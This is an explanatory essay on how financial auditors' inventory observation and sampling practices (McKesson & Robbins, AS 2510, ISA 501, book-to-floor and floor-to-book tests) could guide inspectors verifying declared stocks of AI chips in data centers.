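# Financial audit inventory observation and sampling as a precedent for compute verification

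## Why auditors count inventory and why chip inspectors would

In an external audit, accountants who do not work for a company examine its financial statements. If the company holds goods in stock (its inventory), the auditors go to the warehouse, where they watch employees count the goods, recount some themselves, and compare the results with the company's records. An inspector who visits a data center to check a declared stock of AI chips is in much the same position, whether sent by a government, a treaty body or the chips' manufacturer. The company or state body that holds the chips, here called the operator, also wrote the declaration, and the inspector has to determine how far to trust it. Auditors have worked on that problem since the late 1930s, while chip inspectors have barely started.

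### What an auditor promises

A company's managers write its financial statements, and an auditor adds an opinion, a short signed report on whether those statements are fair in all material respects. An error is material if it is large enough to change the decision of someone relying on the figures, such as a lender. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which the profession defines as a high level of assurance, short of certainty. A clean opinion can be wrong even when the auditor followed every rule, because auditors examine samples and depend on documents and interviews, and a skilled liar can deceive a careful auditor.

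That is a modest promise, but a chip inspector probably could not honestly make a stronger one, because a large data center can hold 100,000 chips and no inspector will open every server.

A line such as "inventory, $50 million" combines several claims, which auditors test separately. Two of them are existence, meaning that every item on the list is really there, and completeness, meaning that every item there is on the list. Either can be true while the other is false. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips but has 12,000. An inspector could find all 10,000 and match every number without learning anything about the other 2,000, because they aren't on the list.

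Most inventory fraud in companies involves reporting stock that doesn't exist. The cost of goods sold in a year is opening stock plus purchases minus closing stock, so each invented dollar of closing stock lowers cost by a dollar and raises profit by a dollar. Chip operators have motives both to overstate and to understate their inventory. An operator that has passed chips to a forbidden buyer needs to keep listing them, while one that wants more computing power than a treaty allows needs to leave some of its chips off the list.

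### McKesson & Robbins

Until 1939, an American auditor could give an opinion on a company's inventory without looking at any of it. A fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, ended this practice. The company's president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was Philip Musica, a convicted swindler. Three of his brothers helped run the fraud, also under false names.

The company had a department that traded in crude drugs, the raw materials of medicines. On paper, it bought them from five Canadian suppliers, who kept the goods in their own warehouses until a dealer called W. W. Smith & Company sold them to customers abroad. The goods and customers were invented, and the brothers produced the purchase orders, invoices, shipping notices and sales records themselves. By the end of 1937, the company was reporting assets of about $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist.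 Roughly $10 million of that was inventory and $9 million was debts owed by the imaginary customers.

The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., compared the stock records for that inventory with purchase invoices, checked the prices and arithmetic, had company officials certify the quantities, and collected written confirmations from the supposed suppliers. The evidence all agreed because it all came from the same few men. The auditors did not go to Canada to inspect the stock, and the accepted practice of the time did not require them to.

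The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, uncovered the fraud in 1938. He wondered why such a profitable department never produced cash, and then found that credit reports on W. W. Smith were forged. Musica killed himself that December. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants, then the profession's national body, made it standard for auditors to attend the physical inventory count and to write directly to the people who supposedly owed the company money, wherever practicable and reasonable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 1940 that the audits had largely conformed in form to the practice of the day, but it blamed the auditors for a lack of vigilance and inquisitiveness in carrying them out.

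This case shows that more documents do not help if the party under inspection controls all of them, and the same is true for chips. It does not show that attending a count is enough. Attendance defeats a fraud that consists only of paper, but it does much less against somebody willing to put something on the shelves, and companies have fooled attending auditors many times since.

The rule remains in the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the audits of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2510*, an auditor who has not been satisfied by the usual attendance at a count cannot rely on the accounting records alone and must always make or observe some physical counts. An auditor who gives an opinion without having observed the inventory "has the burden of justifying the opinion expressed". The standard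 also covers goods in an outside warehouse, which is where Musica claimed to keep the drugs. The auditor ordinarily gets written confirmation directly from the warehouse. If the goods are a significant part of the company's assets, the auditor must do more, such as observing a count there or testing how the owner of the goods vetted the warehouse. Many servers are in buildings that the servers' owners don't own, so an inspector would often face this situation.

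Outside the United States most auditors follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISA), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues, or national versions of them. Three pairs of standards matter most for counting things:

| Subject | PCAOB standard | International standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attending the count | AS 2510, Auditing Inventories | ISA 501, on evidence for selected items, including inventory |
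| Choosing what to examine | AS 2315, Audit Sampling | ISA 530, Audit Sampling |
| Fraud | AS 2401, Consideration of Fraud | ISA 240, on the auditor's responsibilities relating to fraud |

### What a chip inspector would be counting

The chips inspectors would count are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which are built for the arithmetic that AI systems need in bulk. A server is a single computer in a metal case, and a server for AI work commonly holds eight accelerators. A rack is a tall cabinet that holds several servers, one above another, and a data center has rows of racks. The manufacturer gives each server and each accelerator a serial number, which appears on a label and often in the chip's circuitry, where software can read it.

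An inspector can count racks by walking down an aisle and servers by looking into the racks, but the accelerators are inside the servers' closed cases. At eight to a server, 100,000 accelerators would fill 12,500 cases. Counting the cases and multiplying by eight is quick, but it assumes that every case holds eight accelerators, which is what a cheat would falsify.

Accelerators also differ in computing power, so a count alone can mislead. Inspectors can add up different chips in H100-equivalents. An H100 counts as one, and an A100, from Nvidia's previous generation, counts as roughly a third, based on its speed at 16-bit arithmetic. An operator who declared 9,000 H100s but had 9,000 A100s would pass a chip count while holding about 3,000 H100-equivalents.

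The register is the operator's itemised list of servers or accelerators, with serial numbers and positions. Export rules and proposed treaties both rely on something like it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, explains that people designing such rules focus on chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical, so an outsider can detect, measure and restrict access to them, and because one company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. But somebody has to go and check the register, and at the moment hardly anybody does. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, makes about 1,500 checks a year on goods of every kind and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Onni Aarne and Grunewald give these figures in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export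 Enforcement* and cite an estimate that smugglers probably moved more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Salehi, a former inspector general of the US Export-Import Bank, describes a recent government audit which found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong.

### What the published proposals ask an inspector to do

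Nearly every proposal for verifying compliance with rules on AI chips includes physical inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the options, rates inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The proposals vary widely in how much detail they give about what inspectors would do on site.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early answer that is still one of the more quantitative ones. It proposes a way to catch a forbidden training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. Every accelerator would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model held in its memory. A trusted directory would record each chip's owner from the factory onward, and inspectors would draw chips at random from it. The inspector would first check that each chip's serial number matches the one requested,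 which also confirms that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. The inspector would then read the log and look for physical signs of tampering with the logging. This could happen at the data center, or the operator could send the chip to a neutral site.

Shavit derives the number of chips to inspect from the share of the stock that a forbidden run would have to occupy. Training Google's PaLM model, for instance, would have occupied 82 H100s for a year. If an operator owns 1,000, a randomly chosen chip has about an 8.2 percent chance of being one of the 82. With monthly inspections, about one in twenty of the 82 would have logged no fingerprint since the last round, which lowers the chance of detection to 7.8 percent per chip inspected. Inspecting 29 chips over the year then leaves just under a 10 percent chance of missing the run. An operator with 100,000 chips would need to have about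 2,980 inspected for the same result. Shavit also estimates that catching somewhat larger runs anywhere in a world stock of ten million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

These calculations assume that the directory is accurate, because a chip missing from it cannot be selected. Shavit's draws do test existence, since an owner who has sold a chip cannot produce it, but completeness depends on monitoring the factories and tracking each chip to its first owner.

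Later proposals split the work similarly, usually with less detail about the visit. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) would have inspectors match chip identifiers to declared inventories, check that only approved models are in use, and look for tampering. They also include options for permanent on-site inspectors and for short-notice visits prompted by suspicion, but they do not say how many chips to check or how to select them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which reappeared in 2025, Scher and Thiergart (2024) have countries declare their data centers, count the chips and keep a registry. Inspectors then confirm the presence of "a random sample of the expected chips", which tests whether declared chips exist, but the report gives no sample size. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI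 chips are already in use and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally, so the first registry would depend heavily on what operators chose to declare.

To test whether a register is complete, these schemes mostly look outside the operator's paperwork, which seems right after McKesson & Robbins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have national authorities collect several years of sales records from chip manufacturers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with the clusters that operators have declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists, among other methods, comparing a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,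 2025) separates the search for hidden data centers and hidden collections of chips from the checking of declarations, and relies partly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services for that search. Each of these methods could reveal that something is missing from a register, but none of them sets out how an inspector in a data hall would pick a server from the floor and look for it on the list, which is the cheapest completeness test that auditors have.

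The other large report of 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, focuses mostly on hardware instead. This hardware could prove, without revealing secrets, what computations a data center has run. The report covers human inspectors in a subsection of about a page.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper on export control, gives the fullest description of a visit, in four steps. First, before the visit, the operator hands over the export license, an inventory list with serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. Second, the inspectors compare the number of chips on site with the declared number, check the serial numbers of a random sample, and test whether equipment works, a precaution that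 follows an alleged deception with dummy servers in 2025. Third, they take photographs that record the time and location. Fourth, they write a report listing the chips verified and any discrepancies, with explanations and recommendations.

An auditor would recognise the outline but ask for much more. Avellar and Grunewald don't say whether the random sample comes from the list or from the racks, which test different things. They give no sample size, and no rule for chips that arrive or leave around the day of the visit. They acknowledge a more basic gap, which is that the bureau's records show what exporters have shipped to a customer over the years, not what should be in the building today. They also note that the bureau's general recordkeeping rules don't require operators to keep an inventory log. Only data centers in one special authorization program have to keep one and report on it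 twice a year. At most sites, the inspector would therefore have no proper register to test.

Very little in these proposals comes from financial auditing. Shavit makes one comparison, that refusing to cooperate would suggest guilt "just as in financial audits". Wasil and colleagues borrow from financial regulation only for whistleblower rewards and the reporting of suspicious payments. They model inspections on the New START nuclear treaty's 18 visits a year, the IAEA's tamper-evident seals and the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections. Scher and Thiergart also take their precedent for shared monitoring from nuclear treaties. Baker and colleagues have an appendix comparing "compute accounting" with other kinds of accounting. They use the term for adding up the computations that an operator declares and checking the total against what the chips could have done, which audits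 the use of known chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites earlier frameworks modelled on financial audits and recommends that auditors know how much computing hardware an AI company has, but its subject is the safety and security of the company as a whole.

The preference for arms control as a precedent makes sense where the operator is a state, because treaty inspectors, unlike most company auditors, are used to hosts who can refuse them entry. Arms control is less useful for clerical work, such as reconciling a list of 100,000 serial numbers that changes every week as parts fail and get replaced.

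Aarne and Grunewald's proposal comes closest to the audit profession, because it would use private auditors, though it leaves most of their technique open. Importers of certain chips would have to hire an accredited private auditor, possibly one of the Big Four accounting firms, who would make random visits, check that the number of servers matches expectations and pick a few for closer inspection. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year. They call that total an upper bound, but it comes to roughly $3,000 a visit, which has to cover travel, the count, the closer inspection and the report, and would not pay for opening many servers.

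## Observing a physical count from planning to reconciliation

When auditors attend an inventory count, the company's employees do nearly all of the counting. The auditors judge whether the employees' method is likely to produce an accurate count, recount a small part of the stock to see whether it did, and rely on the employees' figures for the rest. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, the UK audit regulator's edition of the international standard, requires an auditor at a count to evaluate management's instructions, watch employees carry them out, inspect the goods, and make test counts, in which the auditor counts selected items and compares the results with the company's. Afterwards the auditor must check that the final inventory records match the count results. Under the PCAOB's AS 2510, the auditor should similarly learn how well the counting method worked and how far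 to rely on what the company reports about quantities and condition.

This division of labour keeps audits affordable, but it assumes that most of the counters are honest. That is often reasonable in a company, where a few managers may be hiding a fraud from everybody else, but less so at a state-run data center, where the whole staff may be under orders to deceive inspectors. A chip inspector should probably make more test counts than an auditor would and give the operator less credit for good procedure. Two or three inspectors still need the operator to count, though, because they can't read thousands of labels in a day.

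The inspections that Avellar and Grunewald propose don't include a count by the operator, so the inspectors would be making test counts against a list that nobody has just verified. Similarly, an auditor who visits closed premises with no staff present learns nothing about how the company counts, and gets only very limited evidence from samples about whether the goods exist, according to *Considerations for remote inventory audit testing* (2021) from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. A chip inspector who wants surprise could still arrive at short notice and ask the operator to start counting that day.

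### Before the count

Auditors read the counting instructions before the count starts. Grant Thornton's *COVID-19 outbreak* (2020), an alert the audit firm wrote for its own staff, lists what to look for. The instructions should explain how supervisors collect the used count sheets or tags and account for the unused ones, and how teams recount. Counters need a way to identify damaged goods and goods that belong to someone else, and to estimate what they can't count, such as a pile of coal. The company also has to control movement between areas and through the loading dock.

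Suppose an inspector is checking a data hall whose register lists 10,000 servers. Not all of them will be running in racks on the day, so the instructions have to cover each state that a server can be in. The register might break down like this:

| Where the register places the servers | Number | How the inspector can check them |
|---|---|---|
| In racks | 9,780 | Read the label on the case |
| Boxed in the storeroom | 90 | Open the box and read the label |
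| On the repair bench | 60 | Read the label and note missing parts |
| At the manufacturer for repair | 50 | Ask the manufacturer directly |
| In transit to the site | 20 | See the shipping papers, then the servers on arrival |
| Total | 10,000 | |

The inspector can see 9,930 of these servers and must trace the other 70. An accountant would also ask who owns them, because goods can belong on a company's balance sheet before they reach its warehouse. Attending a count helps establish that goods exist but, as Grant Thornton notes, not necessarily that the company owns them. For export control, a server's location and user matter more than its legal owner, so the rules for the register should specify when a server joins and leaves it.

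The inspector also needs a plan of the site, including the rooms that the operator describes as empty, to decide where to send people. Many data centers rent space to several companies, so the counters need a reliable way to tell the operator's servers from any that belong to other tenants in the same hall. If the operator has several halls, servers moved between them could be counted twice. To avoid this, the inspector can ask for counts in all the halls on the same day or compare serial numbers between them.

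Somebody then has to set the cut-off, the moment that determines which arrivals and departures belong in the count. Auditors usually write down the numbers of the last delivery note and the last dispatch note before the cut-off, and later check that the company recorded each shipment on the correct side of it. In the data hall, the cut-off might be 6 p.m. on January 22. If a pallet of 20 servers arrives at 7 p.m., it stays out of the count even though the counters can see it. Without a cut-off, an operator could explain away almost any difference between the count and the records by claiming that servers had just left or just arrived.

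The plan should also cover the inspectors' own staffing. An audit firm that can't send enough people to a count, or can't reach all the places it needs to, must address the shortfall, and ICAEW's *Q&A* (2024) lists withdrawing from the audit as one option. A government agency can't reasonably withdraw from its own inspections, but it can refuse to certify a site that it didn't have enough people to cover.

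### During the count

In the data hall, the operator's employees should work in pairs, with one reading or scanning the serial number on each server and the other recording it. Neither should be responsible for the racks they are counting. It also helps if their sheets don't show the expected serial numbers, because a tired counter could tick them off without looking. At a minute per server, 20 pairs would need about eight hours to count the 9,780 servers in the racks. The inspectors walk the aisles with the pairs to check that they follow the instructions and don't skip awkward places.

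Counters in a warehouse often attach a numbered tag to each item or pallet after counting it. Tags stop a second team from counting the same goods, and an auditor can look for untagged goods to see what the counters missed. The auditor also notes which tag numbers the counters used and which they didn't, because someone could take a blank tag out of the building and later fill it in for goods that never existed.

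A data hall could use numbered seals in the same way. With four servers to a rack, the 9,780 servers fill 2,445 racks. When a counting pair finishes a rack, an inspector puts seals with the same number across the front and rear doors, so nobody can take a server out without breaking one. If the inspectors brought 2,500 pairs of seals, they should leave with 55 pairs. An intact seal is evidence only that the door has stayed shut since the count, not of what was in the cases when the inspector applied it.

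Movement has to stop while the pairs work, or a server could be moved from a counted rack to an uncounted one and counted twice. Warehouses usually close the loading dock or keep new deliveries in a separate area. A data center can suspend planned installations and removals for eight hours without much trouble, but servers may still fail during that time. The simplest rule is to leave a failed server where it is until the count ends. If the operator has to replace something urgently, an inspector goes along and records the serial numbers of the old and new hardware.

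The computers can keep running during the count. A pair can usually read a server's serial number from a label or a pull-out tab without touching the power. Most servers of this kind also contain a small management computer that can report the serial number over the network, and software on the server can read the serial numbers of its accelerators. Comparing these readings with the labels is an easy way to catch mistakes. But the readings arrive through the operator's network, so they are not independent evidence, and separate tests are needed to show whether a label or an electronic reading is genuine.

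An inspector usually can't see the accelerators themselves unless the server is switched off and opened. The operator would move the work to other machines, shut down the chosen server, open it in front of the inspector and restart it. Losing a server may force a large training run to go back to its last saved state, but operators already handle this when hardware fails. In a hall of 10,000 servers, one server is 0.01% of capacity, so an operator who says that opening even a few is impossible should have to explain why.

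Inspectors should be more suspicious of boxes in the storeroom than of servers in racks, because a boxed server produces no heat, noise or network traffic. Grant Thornton has its auditors ask for boxes to be opened where they see a risk that the company has falsified its stock, for instance because it has borrowed against it. Nearly every chip inspection carries that risk, and 90 boxes is few enough to open them all. A server on the repair bench may have only six of its eight accelerators, with the other two in a drawer. The inspector should list loose accelerators separately, or the same chip could be counted twice, once as part of its server and again as a spare.

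During the count, the inspectors make test counts by tracing some entries from the count sheets to the racks and some servers from the racks to the sheets. The explanatory notes in the FRC edition of ISA 501 describe both directions as evidence about whether the count records are complete and accurate. They also recommend obtaining copies of the completed count records, so that the auditor can later check that nobody changed the figures between the count and the final list. In the data hall, the inspectors should take a copy of the full scan file before they leave the building, because a copy that the operator emails a week later is much weaker evidence.

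### Reconciling the count with the declaration

After the visit, the auditor traces each test count to the company's final inventory list and checks that the whole list agrees with the count sheets. The company corrects its records where they differ from the count, and Grant Thornton includes tests of those corrections among its evidence that stock exists. A chip inspector should examine such corrections too. If the pairs find 9,926 servers where the register has 9,930, each missing server needs a dated explanation that someone can check, such as a receipt from a scrap dealer, before the operator deletes its line.

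Often the count and the declaration have different dates. Under ISA 501, an auditor must then test whether the company properly recorded the changes in between. If the count came before the reporting date, the auditor rolls it forward by adding later arrivals and subtracting later departures. If the count came afterwards, the auditor rolls it back by doing the reverse. Suppose the operator had to declare its servers as of December 31, and the count on January 22 confirmed all 10,000, including the 70 away from the site. The movement log shows that 240 servers joined the register between the two dates and 90 left it:

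10,000 − 240 + 90 = 9,850

The December declaration should therefore have been 9,850. That figure is only as reliable as the movement log. Suppose the operator declared 9,850 servers but had only 9,350, because it had sold 500 to a forbidden buyer. In January it borrows 500 servers from another company and leaves them out of the log. The count is then 10,000, the calculated December figure is 9,850, and the false declaration passes.

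Serial numbers give chip inspectors a defence here that an auditor counting sacks of flour doesn't have. If the operator had to hand over the itemised register on December 31, the inspector can compare it line by line with the list from the count. The serial numbers of the 500 borrowed servers would be neither on the December register nor among the 240 logged arrivals. To pass this check, the operator would have to relabel the servers and falsify the serial numbers they report electronically. A treaty or export license should therefore require the full list on the reporting date, because it is much easier for an operator to make a total match a later count.

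ICAEW advises that the longer the delay between the count and the reporting date, the less likely a reconciliation is to work, especially where goods turn over quickly. Grant Thornton suggests that its member firms consider requiring teams to consult colleagues when the gap is more than three months. For the records used in a roll-forward, it rates reports taken directly from the company's main system as less risky than manual or customised ones, and it says that records with many errors in the last audit deserve more testing. AI servers stay in place for years, so a data center has far fewer movements than a grocery warehouse, and its count should be easier to roll back. But parts move more often than servers do, so an inspector tracking individual accelerators will have many more changes to check.

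### When running records can replace a full count

Many companies have replaced the annual count, for which they closed their warehouses, with cycle counts, which each cover part of the stock. They use these counts to check what auditors call a perpetual record, a running record that the company updates with every arrival and departure. In some companies, the cycle covers all stock at least once a year. According to ICAEW, an auditor who has tested such a system and found it effective may need only limited testing at year end.

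Under PCAOB standards, the auditor can also usually observe counting during the year or after it ends, if the company keeps good running records and periodically compares them with physical counts. A company may estimate its stock by statistical sampling instead of counting every item. The auditor then has to be satisfied that the sampling plan is valid, that the company applied it properly, and that the results would be substantially the same as those of a full yearly count. The auditor must still attend as many counts as seem necessary.

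Cycle counting suits data centers because a good register is already a running record. An operator with 10,000 servers could count 200 a week and finish in 50 weeks. Two people could do each week's count in an afternoon, without a site-wide freeze, and inspectors could attend in a few weeks of their choosing. The weakness is that the operator knows which racks have been counted and could move servers from them into the next week's racks. Inspectors could guard against this by keeping every week's scan file and looking for serial numbers that appear twice. They could also choose the week's racks themselves on the morning of the count. I would be reluctant to start a new inspection regime with cycle counts. A full count should come first, because cycle counts check a running record that has to be right at the outset.

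AS 2510 doesn't let an auditor rely on records alone, even good ones, and the McKesson & Robbins case shows why. An auditor who has not observed the stock in any of the usual ways must see some physical counting, test the transactions since the reporting date, and inspect the records of the company's own counts. The international standard is a little looser. In the FRC edition, an auditor who finds attendance impracticable may use other procedures, and has to modify the audit opinion only if those don't produce enough evidence. Chip inspectors would do better to copy the American rule, since an operator with something to hide has a strong incentive to make attendance impracticable.

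AS 2510 is more flexible about inventory from earlier years. An auditor who takes on a new client can accept those figures without having seen the goods, by testing old transactions, reviewing old count records and checking whether past profit margins look plausible. The PCAOB permits this only if the auditor is satisfied with the current inventory. Similarly, an inspector visiting a data center for the first time could confirm the current servers first, then use purchase records and old electricity bills to assess earlier declarations.

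### Watching a count by video

During the pandemic, many auditors watched counts by video because they couldn't travel. ISA 501 requires attendance unless it is impracticable, but doesn't specify whether the auditor has to be in the building. ICAEW's *Q&A* (2025) therefore treats video as permissible if it provides enough good evidence, while noting that a visit often provides the best evidence. An auditor who watches by video may need larger samples and more senior staff, because someone could manipulate the count off camera. These additions may make video no more efficient than a visit.

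Bob Dohrer, then chief auditor at the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), described ways to observe inventory remotely in the Journal of Accountancy's *How auditors can test inventory without a site visit* (2020), cautioning that the advice did not necessarily apply to listed companies. Dohrer was fairly comfortable with a live feed in which somebody on site walks where the auditor directs and answers questions, but less comfortable with recordings. Some people had suggested showing that day's newspaper to prove when a recording was made. A long recording may also have to be cut into pieces, and every break casts doubt on the whole. Dohrer preferred to have an outsider hold the camera, then an internal auditor, then an employee with no part in stock records, shipping or receiving.

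Other precautions deal with what the camera doesn't show. ICAEW points out that people can move goods in and out of frame, and advises auditors to wait until the call has begun to name the items they want to see. Grant Thornton has the company film the entire facility, and treats an inability to provide live video as a possible sign of fraud. It also suggests visiting within a few months to make some test counts and rolling those back to the date of the video. PCAOB's *Staff Observations and Reminders during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes one audit team that used known landmarks to confirm where a live feed was coming from, and another that rehearsed with the company beforehand to test the equipment.

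Landmarks would be scarce in a data hall, where one row of racks looks much like the next. An inspector could ask for an unbroken shot from the street to the chosen rack, though metal in the building may block the signal. Even with an unbroken shot, talking with the person holding the camera no longer proves much about whether the footage is real. Dohrer's confidence in live video dates from 2020, and Avellar and Grunewald, who include auditor-directed walkthroughs among their options for chip exports, warn that operators could stage them or use AI to generate the feed.

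Experience from ordinary audits also suggests caution about remote observation. In 2022, PCAOB staff spoke to more than 200 chairs of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's audit. According to CAQ's (2023) summary, remote work seemed to suit low-risk tasks, such as checking cash records, better than inventory observation. The chairs were giving impressions rather than measurements, but they had no obvious reason to prefer expensive visits. For chips, video looks most useful for small follow-ups at a site that inspectors have already counted in person, such as confirming that the 20 servers in transit have arrived. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest running a cheap electronic check on chips' locations first, then following up any anomaly with a video call or a visit.

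### The stalled revision of AS 2510

The PCAOB might have settled how far American auditors of listed companies can rely on video. It inherited AS 2510 from the AICPA in 2003 as an interim standard, and its staff later described the requirements as among the oldest PCAOB rules still in effect. Williams (2023) announced in *PCAOB Chair Williams Delivers Remarks at Standards and Emerging Issues Advisory Group* that the board had put inventory on its medium-term agenda. The same month, the staff asked its advisers whether virtual observation could "completely substitute for in person attendance" and what auditors do when a company hires an outside firm to count its inventory. Ho (2025) reported in *PCAOB Staff Is Making Rapid Progress on Subsequent Events Project* that the inventory project had moved to the short-term agenda in May 2024, with a proposal expected in 2025.

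In July 2025 the PCAOB's agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, and Rulemaking Projects*, still gave that date. The board's leadership then changed, and in May 2026 the new leaders dropped nearly all pending projects, keeping only research on technology from the 2025 agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). The board asked the public about its priorities that June. *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026) does not list inventory among the candidate projects.

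As of late November 2026, PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists current projects on fraud, auditor independence, illegal acts, companies at risk of failure, and letters to underwriters, but still none on inventory. The board may take up more of the interim standards later, and until then they remain in force substantially as it adopted them. The international standard-setter is not rewriting its inventory standard either. Its August 2026 proposals, described in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), revise three other standards and make consequential changes elsewhere. They would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas the present rules require them only to consider it, and they name authenticity as a factor that can matter.

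## Testing from records to floor and from floor to records

An inspector can check individual servers against the register by starting from either one. In a book-to-floor test, the inspector picks entries from the register and looks for those servers in the hall to check whether they exist. In a floor-to-book test, the inspector picks servers in the hall and looks for their entries in the register to check whether it is complete. The two tests are easy to confuse because both involve reading labels and ticking a list.

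### How to carry out each test

For a book-to-floor test, the inspector selects random lines from a copy of the register. One line might list a server with a particular serial number in rack 812, second from the bottom. The inspector goes there and checks the serial number on the case, the model and any other recorded details against the register. If the operator says a missing server is being repaired, the inspector can check the repair bench. The inspector shouldn't accept a similar server instead, because an operator can always produce some other server, even if the listed one doesn't exist.

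Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, an auditor who can't examine a selected item considers what the result would be if that item were an error. If that would change the conclusion, the auditor should look for other evidence. The auditor should also ask whether the reason the item couldn't be examined casts doubt on the honesty of managers or employees.

A book-to-floor test can take place outside the data center. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the export bureau draw serial numbers from a central registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline helps show that the chip was already in the country. They expect little disruption to data centers, since operators in one study of 1,056 accelerators already replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults. Like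 Shavit's random draws from a directory of chips, though, these requests test only existence.

In a floor-to-book test, the inspector selects a server in the hall, writes down its serial number and position, and searches the register for that number. If the number is missing, the server is unregistered, unless it belongs to another tenant. The operator must hand over the register before the inspector starts choosing servers. Otherwise, someone could add a missing entry before the inspector checks.

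Textbooks sometimes call these tests "sheet to floor" and "floor to sheet". In McGraw-Hill Education's *EarthWear Cases* (2014), a teaching case about a clothing company, the auditor's floor-to-sheet test starts from the tags that employees filled in during the count. Strictly, this tests one company record against another, because the auditor can't select goods that nobody tagged. It may be good enough if the auditor has watched the tagging and looked for untagged goods. A chip inspector should select physical servers rather than tags.

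### Why neither test can replace the other

AS 2315 states that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to select from a source that includes the omitted items. The PCAOB treats the choice of an unsuitable procedure as a nonsampling risk, meaning the auditor could reach the wrong conclusion even after examining every item. In its example, an auditor who writes to customers about the debts a company has recorded can't rely on this to reveal debts the company left out. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, in the Australian edition of the international standards, similarly warns that doing more of a procedure helps only if the procedure is relevant to the risk.

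Suppose a register lists 10,000 servers, of which 400 do not exist. The hall holds 9,900 servers, of which 300 are not on the register.

| | On the register | Not on the register |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor | 9,600 | 300 |
| Not on the floor | 400 | Unknown |

In a book-to-floor test, the inspector draws from the 10,000 register lines in the left-hand column, which include the 400 false lines but none of the 300 unregistered servers. In a floor-to-book test, the inspector draws from the 9,900 servers in the top row, which include the 300 unregistered servers but none of the 400 false lines. Neither test covers the bottom right-hand cell, unregistered servers located elsewhere.

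One test can replace both only in a complete count. If the inspector ticked off the line for every server in the hall, 400 lines would remain unticked. But at a large site, the inspectors' own test counts cover only a sample, so they need to select items from both the records and the floor.

Comparing totals is much worse than either test. The register and the floor differ by only 100 servers, or 1 percent, which an operator could plausibly put down to repairs and late paperwork. The difference hides 700 errors, because the 300 unregistered servers offset 300 of the 400 false lines. Managers of ordinary warehouses know this problem. The *Executive Guide* (2002) from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes inventory counts at 12 sites run by seven companies with a reputation for good inventory management. After a count, sites measured both net corrections, in which surpluses cancel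 shortages, and gross corrections, in which they don't. One site expected net corrections to stay within 2 percent of the value counted. If all servers had the same value, the hall in this example would meet that target with a net error of 1 percent, despite a gross error of 7 percent.

The same objection applies to the comparison of actual with expected power draw in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At about 10 kilowatts a server, the servers on the example's register would draw 100 megawatts and those in the hall 99, a difference that ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. The comparison can reveal a large surplus, but it can't show that the servers using the power are the ones on the list.

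### Both tests on Air Force equipment

A recent American audit used both tests on real equipment. In GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026), auditors visited contractors who hold equipment belonging to the US Air Force. They chose records and looked for the equipment, then chose equipment they could see and looked for the records. At three of the sites they found these errors:

| Site | Errors among items chosen from the records | Errors among items chosen from the floor |
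|---|---|---|
| Sheppard Air Force Base | 0 of 73 | 2 of 17 |
| Reliance Test & Technology, Eglin Air Force Base | 14 of 58 | 4 of 38 |
| Standard Aero, San Antonio | 31 of 68 | 27 of 36 |

If the auditors at Sheppard had stopped after the book-to-floor test, they would have reported perfect records. They found one item with a wrong label and another that was not in the system when they did the floor-to-book test. At Eglin, the contractor had returned all 14 missing items to the Air Force, but nobody had updated the records. At Standard Aero, 21 of the 27 floor items were in neither the Air Force's records nor the contractor's.

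The other six floor items at Standard Aero show why a register needs serial numbers. The Air Force system identified equipment only by stock number, which every item of the same type shares, so each of the six could have matched several records. A data center register that listed "H100 server, quantity 10,000" would cause the same difficulty, because the operator could point to that line for any server an inspector picked.

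GAO blames poor recordkeeping for the results. Chip inspectors should expect some honest operators to have bad registers too, so an unmatched server is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Inspectors should also report the two tests separately. The summary at the front of the Air Force report combines them, stating that the auditors could not locate 58 of 104 sampled items at Standard Aero. But 27 of those 58 were items the auditors had seen on the floor and could not match to a record. Of the 31 errors found when testing from records to floor, only 11 were missing items, and most of the rest were wrong quantities. In a chip inspection, combining the results this way could make it impossible to tell an operator who had sold servers from one who had hidden some.

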